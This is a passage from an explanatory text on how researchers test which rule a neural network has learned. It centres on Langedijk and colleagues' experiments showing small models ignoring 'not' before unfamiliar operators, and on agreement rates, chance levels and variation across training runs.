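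These controls guard against false matches, but researchers also need to know that the test would detect a model that does read t as t′. They can run the scoring program on g's own answers, for which it should report agreement with g on every item. With a language model, they can also state the substitution in the prompt. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes a model that was told that "letter" means "mouse" and then had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. If a substitution test finds no effect even after such an instruction, the items or the scoring are probably faulty.

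### Editing the operator or the numbers that identify it

RobustLR combines edits to operators, most of which change the correct answer, with rewrites that keep it. A model whose answers don't depend on the operators should do badly on the edits and well on the rewrites, while a model that fails after any change should do badly on both. With "unknown" items included, RoBERTa-Large scored 1.00 on new theories like those in training, 0.89 on the rewrites and 0.47 on the edits. Three computer science students who labelled a sample scored 0.91 on the rewrites and 0.88 on the edits.

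The model's results seem to fit the first description, but the scoring overstates its performance on the rewrites. Sanyal and colleagues use the weighted F1 score, which combines two kinds of error for each label, calculated over the original theory and its variants together. A model that solves only the original in each pair of original and rewrite still scores 0.67 on the pair. RoBERTa-Large scored 0.79 on contrapositives, which replace "if p, then q" with "if not q, then not p". If it solved all the originals, it solved fewer than 40% of the contrapositives. Scoring the edited items separately would avoid this overstatement.

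*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, March 2026) leaves the operators out of the input. A small Transformer receives five whole numbers, a, b, c, d and u, and has to work out which two operators satisfy (a op₁ b) op₂ c = d. It then applies them to a, b and u and writes out the calculation, naming the operators. The seven operators act on the binary digits of numbers from 0 to 63 and form 49 ordered pairs.

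For the substitution test, Gray held out the pair exclusive "or" followed by "or" and trained the model on the other 48 pairs. Over three seeds, the models solved an average of 73.2% of new problems with the held-out pair. For example, suppose a = 5, b = 3, c = 2 and d = 6. The exclusive "or" of 5 and 3 is 6, and 6 "or" 2 is 6. No other pair of the seven operators fits these numbers. If d changes to 12, the only pair that fits keeps the exclusive "or" but replaces the "or" with a left shift, which here doubles the 6.

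Gray started from 200 such problems and either replaced c and d with values that implied a different second operator, or replaced a and b with values that implied a different first operator. The model identified the new operator in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the operator. When a and b changed, it gave the same second operator as before in 94% to 100% of cases. A model that guessed the second operator from a and b alone would have kept its old answer when c and d changed.

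For the control, Gray replaced single numbers with random values. A new value for u, which doesn't affect which operators fit, changed the model's first operator in 3.0% of cases and its second in 1.7%. A new value for a or b changed the first operator in more than 70% of cases, and a new value for c or d did the same to the second. Each edit replaced one number with another, so editing alone can't explain the difference.

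The test is weaker evidence about the held-out pair, because changing one of its operators almost always produces a pair that the model saw in training. The 77% to 100% figures therefore mainly show which numbers the model uses to identify each operator. The 73.2% figure is better evidence of how well the model learned the held-out pair.

Gray's design can't test whether a model misreads an operator, since the model's input never contains one. RobustLR can, and it already contains some of the necessary pairs. One set has the rule "if p and t, then q" with the fact p, and another has "if p or t, then q" with the same fact. Sanyal and colleagues graded every answer against the correct label of its own item. To test whether a model reads "and" as "or", researchers could grade its answers to the "and" items with the labels of the matching "or" items.

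## A full example: do models ignore "not" in combinations they never saw?

A person who knows what "not" and "or" mean can work out "not (a or b)" without having seen "not" applied to "or". Langedijk and colleagues tested whether neural networks can do the same by training small networks on logical formulas that lacked one such combination, then including it in the test set. When the networks failed, the researchers considered whether a model might be ignoring "not" in the unfamiliar combination or applying it to the wrong part of the formula.

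### The task and the models

The models have to find a satisfying assignment, a choice of values that makes a given formula true. For "(not a) and (b or c)", one answer is "a false, b true", which leaves out c because the formula is true whatever c is. The researchers accept such partial assignments as long as the missing variables make no difference. The formulas have up to five variables, a to e, and each can be true, false or absent from the output. That gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible outputs, not counting the empty one. On average, 29% of them are correct for a given formula.

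The formulas contain "not", "and", "or", exclusive "or" and "if and only if", which is true when both sides have the same value. Every operator comes before its arguments, so a model receives "not (a or b)" as the sequence "not, or, a, b".

The formulas come from a collection of one million that Hahn and colleagues generated at random and released in 2021, each with one answer from a conventional solver program. The training set has 800,000 of them. In the original collection, an operator's second argument was on average twice as long as its first. A Transformer trained on these formulas solved 94.5% of new ones from the same source, but only 56.6% when the arguments were swapped throughout, which doesn't change what a formula means. An ordinary test set would not have shown this weakness. Langedijk and colleagues removed the imbalance by swapping arguments at random in half the cases, and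 a Transformer trained on the result did equally well with the arguments in either order.

Each model has an encoder, which reads the formula, and a decoder, which writes the assignment. The decoder is always a Transformer, but the researchers compared four encoders:

- a standard Transformer, which numbers the symbols from left to right;
- a tree Transformer, which instead marks each symbol's place in the structure of the formula;
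- a graph convolutional network, or graph network for short, in which each symbol exchanges information only with the operator above it and the arguments below it;
- an LSTM, which reads the symbols one after another.

All four are tiny by current standards, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. With the full training data, they solved 94%, 91%, 87% and 90% of new formulas respectively. The standard Transformer reproduced the solver's exact answer for 58% of its training formulas and 56% of new ones, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

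### Removing one pattern at a time

Langedijk and colleagues then made seven more training sets, each missing a different pattern. Four of the patterns concern what "not" applies to, and the other three concern the arguments of "and" and "if and only if".

| Held-out pattern | Share of original training formulas | How the researchers removed it |
|---|---|---|
| "not" applied to "or" | 41% | rewrote not (A or B) as (not A) and (not B) |
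| "not" applied to "and" | 41% | rewrote not (A and B) as (not A) or (not B) |
| "not" applied to exclusive "or" | 25% | rewrote it as A if and only if B |
| "not" applied to the variable b | 47% | deleted the formulas |
| "and" with a negated first argument | 52% | swapped the arguments, or rewrote (not A) and (not B) as not (A or B) |
| "and" with exclusive "or" as an argument | 26% | deleted the formulas |
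| "if and only if" with a negated argument | 49% | deleted the formulas |

The paper swaps the labels P1 and P2 between its tables, so readers looking up these patterns should go by their names.

The first two rewrites are De Morgan's laws. "Neither a nor b is true" means the same as "a is false and b is false", and "a and b are not both true" means the same as "a is false or b is false". A long formula may need several passes. For example, "not ((a or b) or c)" becomes "(not (a or b)) and (not c)". This still applies "not" to "or", so a second pass gives "((not a) and (not b)) and (not c)".

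Rewriting the formulas instead of deleting them keeps the training set at 800,000 formulas, and every stored answer remains correct because each new formula is true in exactly the same cases as the one it replaces. A model trained without "not or" therefore still learns from formulas that mean "neither a nor b". Its training set also has "not" applied to "and", exclusive "or", "if and only if" and all five variables. But no training formula has "not" in front of "or", so ignoring this "not" and moving it elsewhere are both consistent with the training data.

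Deleting formulas shrank the training set, in two cases by almost half, so a low score after a deletion could come partly from having less data.

To test the models, the researchers combined their 17 templates and 13 subformulas with different contents. A subformula such as "not (A or B)" has two slots, and each slot can hold any of six expressions, from a single variable to a short formula such as "c and d". Each pairing of a template with a subformula gives 36 formulas, for a total of 7,956. For every formula with "not" in front of "and", "or" or exclusive "or", the researchers added a version with the "not" moved inside. Removing unusable and duplicate items left 8,301 formulas. A randomly chosen partial assignment is correct for 26% of them on average.

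### Which patterns the models could handle

The table shows the percentage of short test formulas with the held-out pattern that each model solved, averaged over training runs.

| Held-out pattern | Standard Transformer | Tree Transformer | Graph network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" applied to "or" | 18 | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| "not" applied to "and" | 35 | 69 | 84 | 70 |
| "not" applied to exclusive "or" | 25 | 59 | 61 | 71 |
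| "not" applied to b | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| "and" with a negated first argument | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| "and" with exclusive "or" as an argument | 97 | 89 | 76 | 92 |
| "if and only if" with a negated argument | 98 | 85 | 89 | 96 |

The standard Transformer handled four of the seven unfamiliar patterns almost perfectly and failed on the three in which "not" applies to an operator. Its failures were specific to the missing pattern. For instance, the model trained without "not or" still solved almost every formula with "not and".

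The number of examples of "not" can hardly explain this. A model that never saw "not b" saw "not" with four other variables, and a model that never saw "not or" saw it with three other operators, which is nearly as much variety. A more likely reason is that negating a variable always means the variable must be false, while the effect of negating an operator depends on the operator. For example, three combinations of values satisfy "not (a and b)", but only one satisfies "not (a or b)". Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the standard Transformer has to learn a separate "not" for each operator.

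The other encoders did much better on "not and" and "not exclusive-or", but they all scored below the 26% guessing level on "not or". That level is an average over the whole test set, though, and a guess is less likely to be right for "not or" than for "not and".

These encoders also had weaknesses that the standard Transformer didn't. The graph network solved only 76% of the formulas with exclusive "or" inside "and", and 57% of those that began with this pattern. The LSTM dropped to 81% when the negated argument of "and" came first; in training it had always come second. The tree Transformer's 85% in the last row needs a different explanation, because the model also did worse on patterns it had seen. For example, it scored 88% on "not exclusive-or", compared with 99% for the tree Transformer trained on all the data. Losing half the training set probably lowered its accuracy in general.

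Scores for the held-out patterns were higher on the long random formulas, where a model can often avoid the unfamiliar "not". The standard Transformer solved 42% of the long formulas with "not or", more than twice its score on the short ones.

### Comparing outputs with and without "not"

To test whether the models ignored "not", Langedijk and colleagues removed the unfamiliar "not" from each formula and compared each model's outputs on the two versions. They replaced "not φ" with "φ", where φ is any formula that begins with the operator in question.

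Suppose the formula is "(not (a or b)) and e", and a model answers the version without "not" with "a true, e true". Its answer to the original formula then falls into one of four categories.

| Outcome | Example of an output for "(not (a or b)) and e" |
|---|---|
| Correct | a false, b false, e true |
| Unchanged | a true, e true |
| Changed to another answer that is valid without "not" | b true, e true |
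| Something else | a true, e false |

The best evidence that the model ignored "not" is an output that stays the same when the word is added. An output that changes to another valid answer for "φ" is weaker evidence. The model may still have ignored "not", but then it's unclear why adding it would change the answer.

Such an output can also come from a different mistake. Suppose a model answers "a or b" with "a true, b false", and responds to "not" by reversing both values. For "not (a or b)" it writes "a false, b true", which is wrong and valid for "a or b", even though the model didn't ignore "not". When "not" covers the entire formula and the output gives every variable a value, any wrong answer to "not φ" makes "φ" true. In that case, the third outcome shows only that the answer was wrong and had changed.

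The paper's figure shows three percentages for each model and pattern on the short test formulas. These add up to about 100, so the last two outcomes can't be separated, and the table combines them as "other errors". The last column gives unchanged outputs as a share of all errors.

| Held-out pattern | Encoder | Correct | Unchanged | Other errors | Unchanged, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
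| "not" applied to "or" | Standard Transformer | 18% | 49% | 33% | 60% |
| | Tree Transformer | 15% | 53% | 32% | 62% |
| | Graph network | 26% | 45% | 29% | 61% |
| | LSTM | 25% | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| "not" applied to "and" | Standard Transformer | 35% | 52% | 13% | 80% |
| | Tree Transformer | 69% | 20% | 11% | 65% |
| | Graph network | 75% | 14% | 11% | 56% |
| | LSTM | 70% | 16% | 14% | 53% |
| "not" applied to exclusive "or" | Standard Transformer | 25% | 64% | 12% | 84% |
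| | Tree Transformer | 59% | 29% | 12% | 71% |
| | Graph network | 61% | 28% | 11% | 72% |
| | LSTM | 78% | 14% | 8% | 64% |

Some of the "correct" rates for the graph network and the LSTM differ from the accuracies in the earlier table by up to 9 percentage points. The inconsistency is in the paper itself.

For the standard Transformer, ignoring "not" is a good description of most errors. With exclusive "or", 64% of all its outputs stayed the same when "not" was added, and these made up more than four-fifths of its mistakes. The description fits the LSTM much less well. On "not or", the LSTM was no more accurate than the others, but only a quarter of its errors were unchanged outputs. The LSTM and the standard Transformer have similar accuracy on this pattern but seem to reach it in different ways, which accuracy scores alone don't show.

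Some outputs will be unchanged by coincidence. This is more likely for "a and b" than for "a or b", because "a and b" has only one complete answer, compared with three for "a or b".

The figure gives all four outcomes for the long random formulas. On "not or", the standard Transformer was correct in 42% of cases, left its output unchanged in 37%, changed to another answer in 10% and did something else in 11%. On exclusive "or", it left its output unchanged in 41% of cases, changed to another answer in 6% and did something else in 5%. The LSTM again differed on "not or", where its most common error was "something else", at 26%. Part of this is ordinary error, since the LSTM fails on about a tenth of long formulas even when it has seen every pattern. The figure's key labels the "something else" outcome "incorrect on both", which could mean either that one output was invalid for both formulas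 or that the model failed both formulas. The split between "something else" and changes to another answer is therefore less certain than the other rates.

### Does the model move "not" instead?

The second alternative rule applies "not" to the first argument of the operator rather than to the operator itself. Under this rule, "not (a or b)" means "(not a) or b". A model could plausibly make this mistake because it has seen "not" in front of a variable many thousands of times but never in front of "or".

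Langedijk and colleagues looked into this rule in preliminary experiments and found that ignoring "not" explained the models' systematic mistakes better. They mention this in a footnote and give no rates for moving, so readers can't tell how much better it was or whether it held for every encoder. However, the paper does print some individual outputs, and readers can check each one against both rules.

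"Not (a or b)" has eight possible outputs that use only a and b. The table shows which are valid under each reading.

| Output | Intended: not (a or b) | "Not" ignored: a or b | "Not" moved: (not a) or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a false, b false | valid | | valid |
| a true, b false | | valid | |
| a false, b true | | valid | valid |
| a true, b true | | valid | valid |
| a true | | valid | |
| a false | | | valid |
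| b true | | valid | valid |
| b false | | | |

The tree Transformer answered "not (a or b)" with "a true, b false". This fits a model that ignores the "not" and solves "a or b", but not one that moves the "not" onto a, because "(not a) or b" is false for these values.

The paper prints two answers to "not (e or c)", where e and c take the places of a and b. The graph network answered "c true", which fits both rules, since a true c satisfies "e or c" as well as "(not e) or c". The LSTM answered "e false", which fits only the moving rule. It makes "(not e) or c" true whatever c is, but it doesn't guarantee "e or c", because c could be false too. The same answer could also come from a model that solves "e or c" with "e true" and then reverses the value. One output isn't enough to tell which of these the LSTM did, but like the low share of unchanged outputs, it suggests that the LSTM doesn't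 simply ignore "not" before "or".

With "and", a model that moves "not" is hard to detect from its errors. The moved version of "not (e and b)" is "(not e) and b", and its only solution, "e false, b true", also satisfies the original formula, so the model would get this formula right every time. The standard Transformer answered "e true, b true", which is wrong and fits only ignoring "not". The other three models gave correct answers with b false, which don't fit moving "not" either. Detecting a model that moves "not" here requires a longer formula, such as "(not (a and b)) if and only if e". When a and b are both false, e has to be true, but under the moved reading it has to be false.

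No formula with exclusive "or" can distinguish a model that moves "not" from one that follows the intended rule. Exclusive "or" is true when its two arguments differ, so reversing the truth value of one argument reverses the result, just as applying "not" to the whole does. "(Not a) exclusive-or b" is therefore equivalent to "not (a exclusive-or b)", and a model that moves "not" would solve every item.

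Moving predicts a perfect score on this pattern, but the standard Transformer got only 25%, so moving can't explain any of its mistakes there. Ignoring can explain most of them. Both Transformers answered "not (a exclusive-or b)" with "a true, b false", which is what a model that ignores "not" might write. The LSTM and the graph network correctly made both variables true. But the graph network made all three variables true in "not ((a exclusive-or b) exclusive-or e)", which contains the same held-out pattern. That answer is wrong and fits ignoring, so no single rule describes the graph network's behaviour on this pattern.

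An output that fits ignoring "not" but doesn't fit moving it could still have another explanation. A model trained without "not or" has learned how to handle "not and", so it might read "not (a or b)" as "not (a and b)". This rule is also consistent with the training data. It fits the tree Transformer's "a true, b false" and the LSTM's "e false", but not the graph network's "c true". The paper doesn't report testing it. A model following this rule would never answer "a true, b true", but a model that ignores "not" could, so counting those answers would help to tell the two rules apart.

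### How far the result reaches

Langedijk and colleagues trained at least two models for each combination of encoder and training set, and they report averages. That is few, because models that differ only in their seed can vary a lot on unfamiliar inputs. The tree Transformer's average of 59% on "not exclusive-or" could come from two similar runs, or from one that nearly mastered the pattern and one that usually failed. The standard Transformer's average of 18% on "not or" is less ambiguous, because if there were two runs, neither can have scored above 36%.

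The comparison between encoders is also tentative because the researchers took well-tested settings for the Transformers from Hahn and colleagues but had to find their own for the graph network and the LSTM. They acknowledge that better settings might have raised those two models' scores.

Every formula in the main training data has a solution, so the models never learned to answer that there is none and always have to produce some assignment, even for a pattern they can't interpret. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) examined the same kind of Transformer and found that the decoder wrote variables and truth values in the right order even when given random noise. A well-formed wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model arrived at any interpretation of the formula. In preliminary experiments for the later study, the researchers added formulas without a solution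 and a special token for "unsatisfiable", but this made no significant difference to how the models handled unfamiliar patterns.

Gray's later results are compatible with those of Langedijk and colleagues if the difficulty lies with "not" in front of an operator rather than with new combinations in general. The small Transformers that Gray trained could apply pairs of operators they had never seen together. On the four pairs Gray analysed in detail, they did better than three simpler methods, two of which solved nothing. When arbitrary letters replaced the operator symbols, accuracy stayed about the same on three of these pairs and rose on the fourth. But Gray's operators each take two numbers or shift one, and none of the pairs has a separate "not" that modifies another operator. The closest equivalent in the study by Langedijk and colleagues is exclusive "or" inside "and", where the standard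 Transformer also succeeded, scoring 97%.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to large language models. Langedijk and colleagues suspect a common cause, since those models also have trouble with "not" in English, but training a large model seven times to repeat the experiment would cost too much. They suggest studying small models instead, after checking that these work internally like the large ones.

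Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent language models in English and found that they repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases after the researchers negated the question. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. This resembles the "unchanged" outcome, but a missing combination is an unlikely cause, because the models' training data contains "not" in a very large number of contexts. However, *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that language models do have internal mechanisms for "not", which suppress the original meaning of a phrase and build a representation of its negation.

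## Measuring agreement and finding the chance level

The error rates from the negation experiment are hard to compare because a model that guesses will seem to ignore "not" more often with some operators than with others. To interpret each rate, researchers need to know what rate a model would reach without following the rule.

The **agreement rate** between a model and a rule is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the rule's answer:

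A(r, S) = (items in S where the model's answer matches rule r) / (all items in S)

Agreement with the intended rule f is ordinary accuracy, and agreement with the alternative rule g is the model's score on the relabelled items. The set S can be the whole test set or only the distinguishing items, D.

### Counting only the items that separate the rules

In an invented test set of 1,000 yes/no items, the two rules give different answers on 600. A model answers the other 400 correctly. On the 600 distinguishing items, it gives the alternative rule's answer 330 times and the intended rule's 270 times.

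| Items | Agreement with the alternative rule | Agreement with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 73% | 67% |
| The 400 on which the rules agree | 100% | 100% |
| The 600 distinguishing items | 55% | 45% |

The 73% looks like good support for the alternative rule, but 40 of those 73 points come from items where both rules give the same answer. If distinguishing items make up a share d of the test set, and the model gets a share c of the others right, then

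A(g, all) = (1 − d)c + d · A(g, D).

Here that is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.73, but the informative figure is the 55% agreement on the distinguishing items. If only 50 of 1,000 items distinguished the two rules, a model that followed the intended rule perfectly would still agree with the alternative on 95% of the test set.

The 55% figure has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 600), or about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 59%. This interval just excludes the 50% expected from guessing and is far below the 100% expected from a model that follows the alternative rule.

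This calculation assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful if they come from templates. Suppose the 600 items came from 20 templates with 30 items each, and the model gave the alternative rule's answer to every item from 11 templates and to none from the other nine. The rate would still be 55%, but the researchers would effectively have only 20 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 33% to 77%.

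### Two possible answers

On distinguishing items with two possible answers, as in the toy "or" example,

A(g, D) = 1 − A(f, D),

so the 55% agreement in the invented example only restates the 45% accuracy. Relabelling is useful here only for finding out which items belong in D.

A rate near 50% can also come from a third rule. Li and colleagues' bracket models that relied on the first symbol scored about 55% when graded by the nesting rule, because about 55% of the test strings began with a closing bracket. If 80% had begun that way, the same models would have scored 80%. Splitting the strings by first symbol would reveal this rule, because these models get nearly all of one group right and nearly all of the other wrong. The score alone doesn't identify the rule, since some deeper models also scored about 55% at points during training without using the first symbol.

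Li and colleagues could recognise the first-symbol group because its 18 models gave nearly identical answers to individual strings. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, can measure this kind of similarity:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of items that two models both get right or both get wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied the statistic to image-recognition networks and people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that the correction for chance is necessary because raw overlap in errors mostly reflects accuracy. For example, two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items if their errors are independent.

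Two runs that each score 55% should agree on 50.5% of items by chance. If they agree on 95%, κ is about 0.90. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that if two models are equally accurate, and one either copies the other's answer or answers independently, κ is the probability of copying. A value of 0.90 would therefore suggest that both runs follow the same rule, even if nobody has identified that rule. Estimating κ precisely takes many items. In Klein and colleagues' simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

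Kappa is less useful for comparing a model with a rule. The alternative rule is wrong on every distinguishing item, and κ is zero whenever one side is always wrong. Over all 1,000 items in the invented example, κ between the model and the alternative rule is 0.49, only slightly above the roughly 0.44 that a model would get by answering the 400 shared items correctly and tossing a coin on the other 600.

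### A preference for one answer

**Chance agreement**, the rate expected from a model that follows neither rule, is not always 50% in a two-answer task. Suppose a model answers "true" on a share p of the distinguishing items, regardless of their content, and the alternative rule answers "true" on a share q. The expected agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the model and the alternative rule each answer "true" on 90% of the items, chance agreement is 82%. If the alternative rule answers "true" on exactly half the items, chance agreement is 50%, however strongly the model prefers one answer. In the toy "or" example, researchers can get this balance by pairing "a or b" with "not (a or b)", where a and b are both true. Reading "or" as exclusive changes the first answer from true to false and the second from false to true.

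Some pairs of rules can disagree in only one direction. Every properly nested string has as many opening as closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts every string that the nesting rule accepts. On all 1,000 of Li and colleagues' distinguishing strings, counting therefore predicts "accept" and nesting predicts "reject". A model that rejected unfamiliar strings by default would look as if it had learned nesting. Li and colleagues observed that models tended to reject these strings early in training, which they attribute to the greater variety of the rejected training examples.

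### Many possible answers

Agreement with the alternative rule is stronger evidence when many wrong answers are possible. A model that reads "−" as "+" should answer 85 to "47 − 38". If its wrong answers were instead spread evenly over 100 numbers, each would have a 1% chance of matching the alternative rule, and the chance of five or more matches in 20 items would be less than one in 700,000. With 20 yes/no items, a model that guesses would get at least five matches more than 99% of the time.

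Answers can also match neither rule, so researchers should report the share that matches each rule and the share that matches neither. If 55% of answers match the alternative rule, 5% match the intended rule and 40% match neither, the alternative rule accounts for 55 of every 95 errors, or 58%.

A model's errors are rarely spread evenly across the possible answers. A model that does arithmetic badly may often be off by ten or repeat a number from the question, and some of those answers will match the alternative rule's. To estimate chance agreement for a particular model, researchers can shuffle the pairing, so that each output is compared with the alternative rule's answer to a different item of the same type. The match rate after shuffling accounts for any general tendency to give certain answers. It doesn't account for errors that depend on the item, such as being off by ten, so researchers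 may need to test those as separate rules.

### Several valid answers

Many formulas in the negation experiment of Langedijk and colleagues have several solutions, so a model that picks values at random will often pass if researchers regrade its answer to "not (a or b)" against "a or b". Researchers can calculate the chance level by counting the valid outputs. This level depends on whether the model may leave out a variable.

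| Formula without "not" | Valid among the 4 complete assignments | Valid among the 8 outputs that may omit a variable |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 3 (75%) | 5 (62.5%) |
| a exclusive-or b | 2 (50%) | 2 (25%) |
| a and b | 1 (25%) | 1 (12.5%) |

Suppose a model always gives complete assignments, and 75% of its outputs satisfy the formula without "not". Guessing would achieve 75% for "or", 50% for exclusive "or" and 25% for "and", so the model is 0, 25 and 50 points above chance. If A is the agreement rate and C the chance level, dividing this excess by the largest possible excess, (A − C) / (1 − C), gives 0, 0.5 and 0.67.

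The same choice affects the chance level for whole test sets. For Langedijk and colleagues' ordinary formulas, it is 29% if outputs may omit variables and 50% if they must set every variable. A trained model doesn't pick evenly from either set of possible outputs. *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the original collection of formulas, gives the example "b or not (a and d)". The solver's stored answer is "a false", but the Transformer answered "d false", which is also correct. Seven of the eight complete assignments for this formula are valid, but only three of the six outputs that set a single variable are. A model that tends to set only one variable therefore has a lower chance level here than one that sets every variable.

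Researchers can also estimate the chance level here by shuffling. They take the model's outputs for other formulas with the same variables and count how many happen to satisfy the formula in question. If a model answers "a true" to everything, its outputs will satisfy "a or b" 100% of the time with or without shuffling, so its agreement is no higher than chance.

### The same average from different runs

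An average of 55% over many training runs could mean that every run scored 55%, or that half the runs scored 100% and the other half 10%. In the second case, no run scores near the average, and the runs differ mostly because they learned different rules.

Suppose researchers test ten runs, five of each kind, on the same 600 distinguishing items. Pooling the 6,000 answers gives a 95% interval of 54% to 56%, while treating each run as one observation gives an interval of roughly 21% to 89%. The second calculation is the right one for predicting what another run would do.

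Such splits are common in practice. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained Transformers to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each mixture of training data. As in the earlier work on this task, the training questions fitted both the intended rule and the rule of moving the first auxiliary. The researchers varied a second set of sentences, which the model only had to copy. Some had a clause in the middle, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", and others had it at the end.

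When none of the copied sentences had a clause in the middle, none of the 50 runs learned the intended rule. When most of them had a clause in the middle and about 10% had it at the end, the runs that stabilized ended near either 100% or 0% accuracy on the distinguishing items. In the other runs, accuracy on these items kept swinging during training while ordinary test accuracy stayed steady, so an intermediate score may just reflect when training stopped.

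The choice of when to stop training can have a similar effect. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), small generative models with the same settings began to learn a rule after anywhere from about 2,000 to 20,000 training steps, depending on the seed. Stopping them all at 10,000 steps would make some look as if they had failed to learn it.

Researchers who use too few runs can miss a rule that the model sometimes learns. If a run is equally likely to learn either of two rules, three runs will all learn the same one 25% of the time, and five runs about 6% of the time. If only one run in ten learns the alternative rule, there is a 12% chance that none of 20 runs will learn it.

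Even ten runs may not be enough to tell whether the results form two groups. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports success rates for models that learn to operate a computer screen. About 40% of the runs clustered near 9% and the rest near 80%, for an average of roughly 52%. With ten runs, a test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, although a comparison of statistical models favoured two groups. The source of the training data also mattered. Three of ten runs scored below 10% when each run used a fresh sample, but none of 24 did when the samples all came from a single batch.

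*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) recommends treating such results as a mixture of successful and failed runs, and analysing the share of successes separately from the scores of the successful runs. For rule learning, the equivalent is to show every run's agreement rate and count how many runs follow each rule.

### What models learn from a single example

In an early study, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, counted runs in this way. They trained small networks on a single example, in which an input of, say, ten a's had to produce 20 b's. At least three rules fit:

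- add ten to the length of the input;
- multiply the length by two;
- memorise the answer and always write 20 b's.

For an input of 12 a's, these rules predict 22, 24 and 20 b's. The researchers trained each network with 100 seeds and tested it on inputs up to three symbols shorter or longer than the training input. They measured the fraction of perfect agreement, which is the share of runs that match a rule on every test input.

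The study compared LSTMs with and without attention, Transformers, and convolutional networks. Attention gives a network access to the whole input while it produces its output, and convolutional networks process short windows of neighbouring symbols. The table shows the percentage of runs that agreed perfectly with each rule.

| Network | Length of training input | Add | Multiply | Memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
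| LSTM without attention | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| | 15 | 7 | 65 | 0 |
| | 20 | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| LSTM with attention | 5 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| | 10 | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| | 15 | 15 | 83 | 0 |
| | 20 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | 5 to 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Transformer | 5 to 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The convolutional networks and Transformers always memorised. Which rule the LSTMs learned depended on the length of the example. With ten symbols, runs of the LSTMs with attention were split among all three rules, so an average of their outputs would have matched none of the rules. Chance is very unlikely to explain these results, because to match a rule, a run has to produce a string of exactly the right length for each of six distinguishing inputs.

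In another task, the networks received strings such as "aaaabaaaa" and had to output the middle symbol, which was also the fifth. On strings of other lengths, 69% of the Transformers always output the middle symbol, as did 30% of the LSTMs with attention and 5% of those without. All the convolutional networks output the fifth symbol. Only eight of the test strings distinguish the two rules, and each has two plausible answers. A run that picked between them at random would match a given rule on all eight once in 256 times, or about 0.4% of the time, which is well below even the 5% for LSTMs without attention.

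These preferences depend on the training set-up as well as the architecture. McCoy, Frank and Linzen found that LSTMs tended towards the linear rule on English questions. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference from their own results to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They used a rate of 50%, compared with 10% in the earlier work, and found that low rates pushed their own networks towards the linear rule. However, the preferred rule changed in only three of the 136 variations of network size and dropout.

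Perfect agreement is a stricter standard on larger test sets. If a run has a 99% chance of matching a rule on each item, independently of the others, it has a 93% chance of matching on all items in a set of seven but only a 0.2% chance in a set of 600. Of Li and colleagues' 270 bracket models, 28 rejected at least 90% of the 1,000 distinguishing strings, but only three rejected all of them, as nesting requires. For larger test sets, a threshold such as 95% is more informative, as long as researchers choose it before seeing the results.

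### Measuring preferences with description length

Kharitonov and Chaabouni introduced a second measure for runs that match no rule perfectly. They train a network on the original examples and then reveal the answers that a rule gives to the test inputs, usually one at a time. Before revealing each answer, they record the probability that the network gives it. They then add the answer to the training data and retrain the network from the same starting point. The description length is

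L = −Σ log p(yₜ | xₜ, all earlier examples),

where yₜ is the rule's answer to input xₜ. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An answer that the network gives a probability of 50% costs 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 1% costs 4.6. A low total means that the network either expected the rule's answers from the start or learned them quickly.

The measure was most useful in a task that resembles the "not" experiment. The networks learned to translate 40 symbols one by one. They also saw some of the symbols with "thrice" in front, which meant the translation should be repeated three times. The test put "thrice" in front of the remaining symbols, and the alternative rule was to ignore "thrice" in front of those symbols.

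When training included "thrice" with 36 of the symbols, 75% of the convolutional networks applied it correctly to the other four, while 82% of the Transformers ignored it. None of the LSTMs agreed perfectly with either rule. For LSTMs with attention, description length still showed a preference for the correct rule, at 62 nats compared with 71 for ignoring "thrice". With only 24 symbols, the preference reversed, at 263 nats for the correct rule and 158 for ignoring "thrice".

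Agreement rates and description length measure somewhat different things. Researchers calculate an agreement rate without showing the model the alternative rule's answers. Measuring description length involves training the model on those answers, so the result also reflects how easily the model can learn the rule once it has evidence for it. Description length also ranks only the rules that researchers propose, so one rule can have a shorter description length than another even if the model follows neither.

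### One wrong answer or all of them

Researchers can also test a language model without retraining it by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct answer and a wrong one. The result depends on how many wrong answers they include. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how much this matters by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some data sets and coherent in others, where a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

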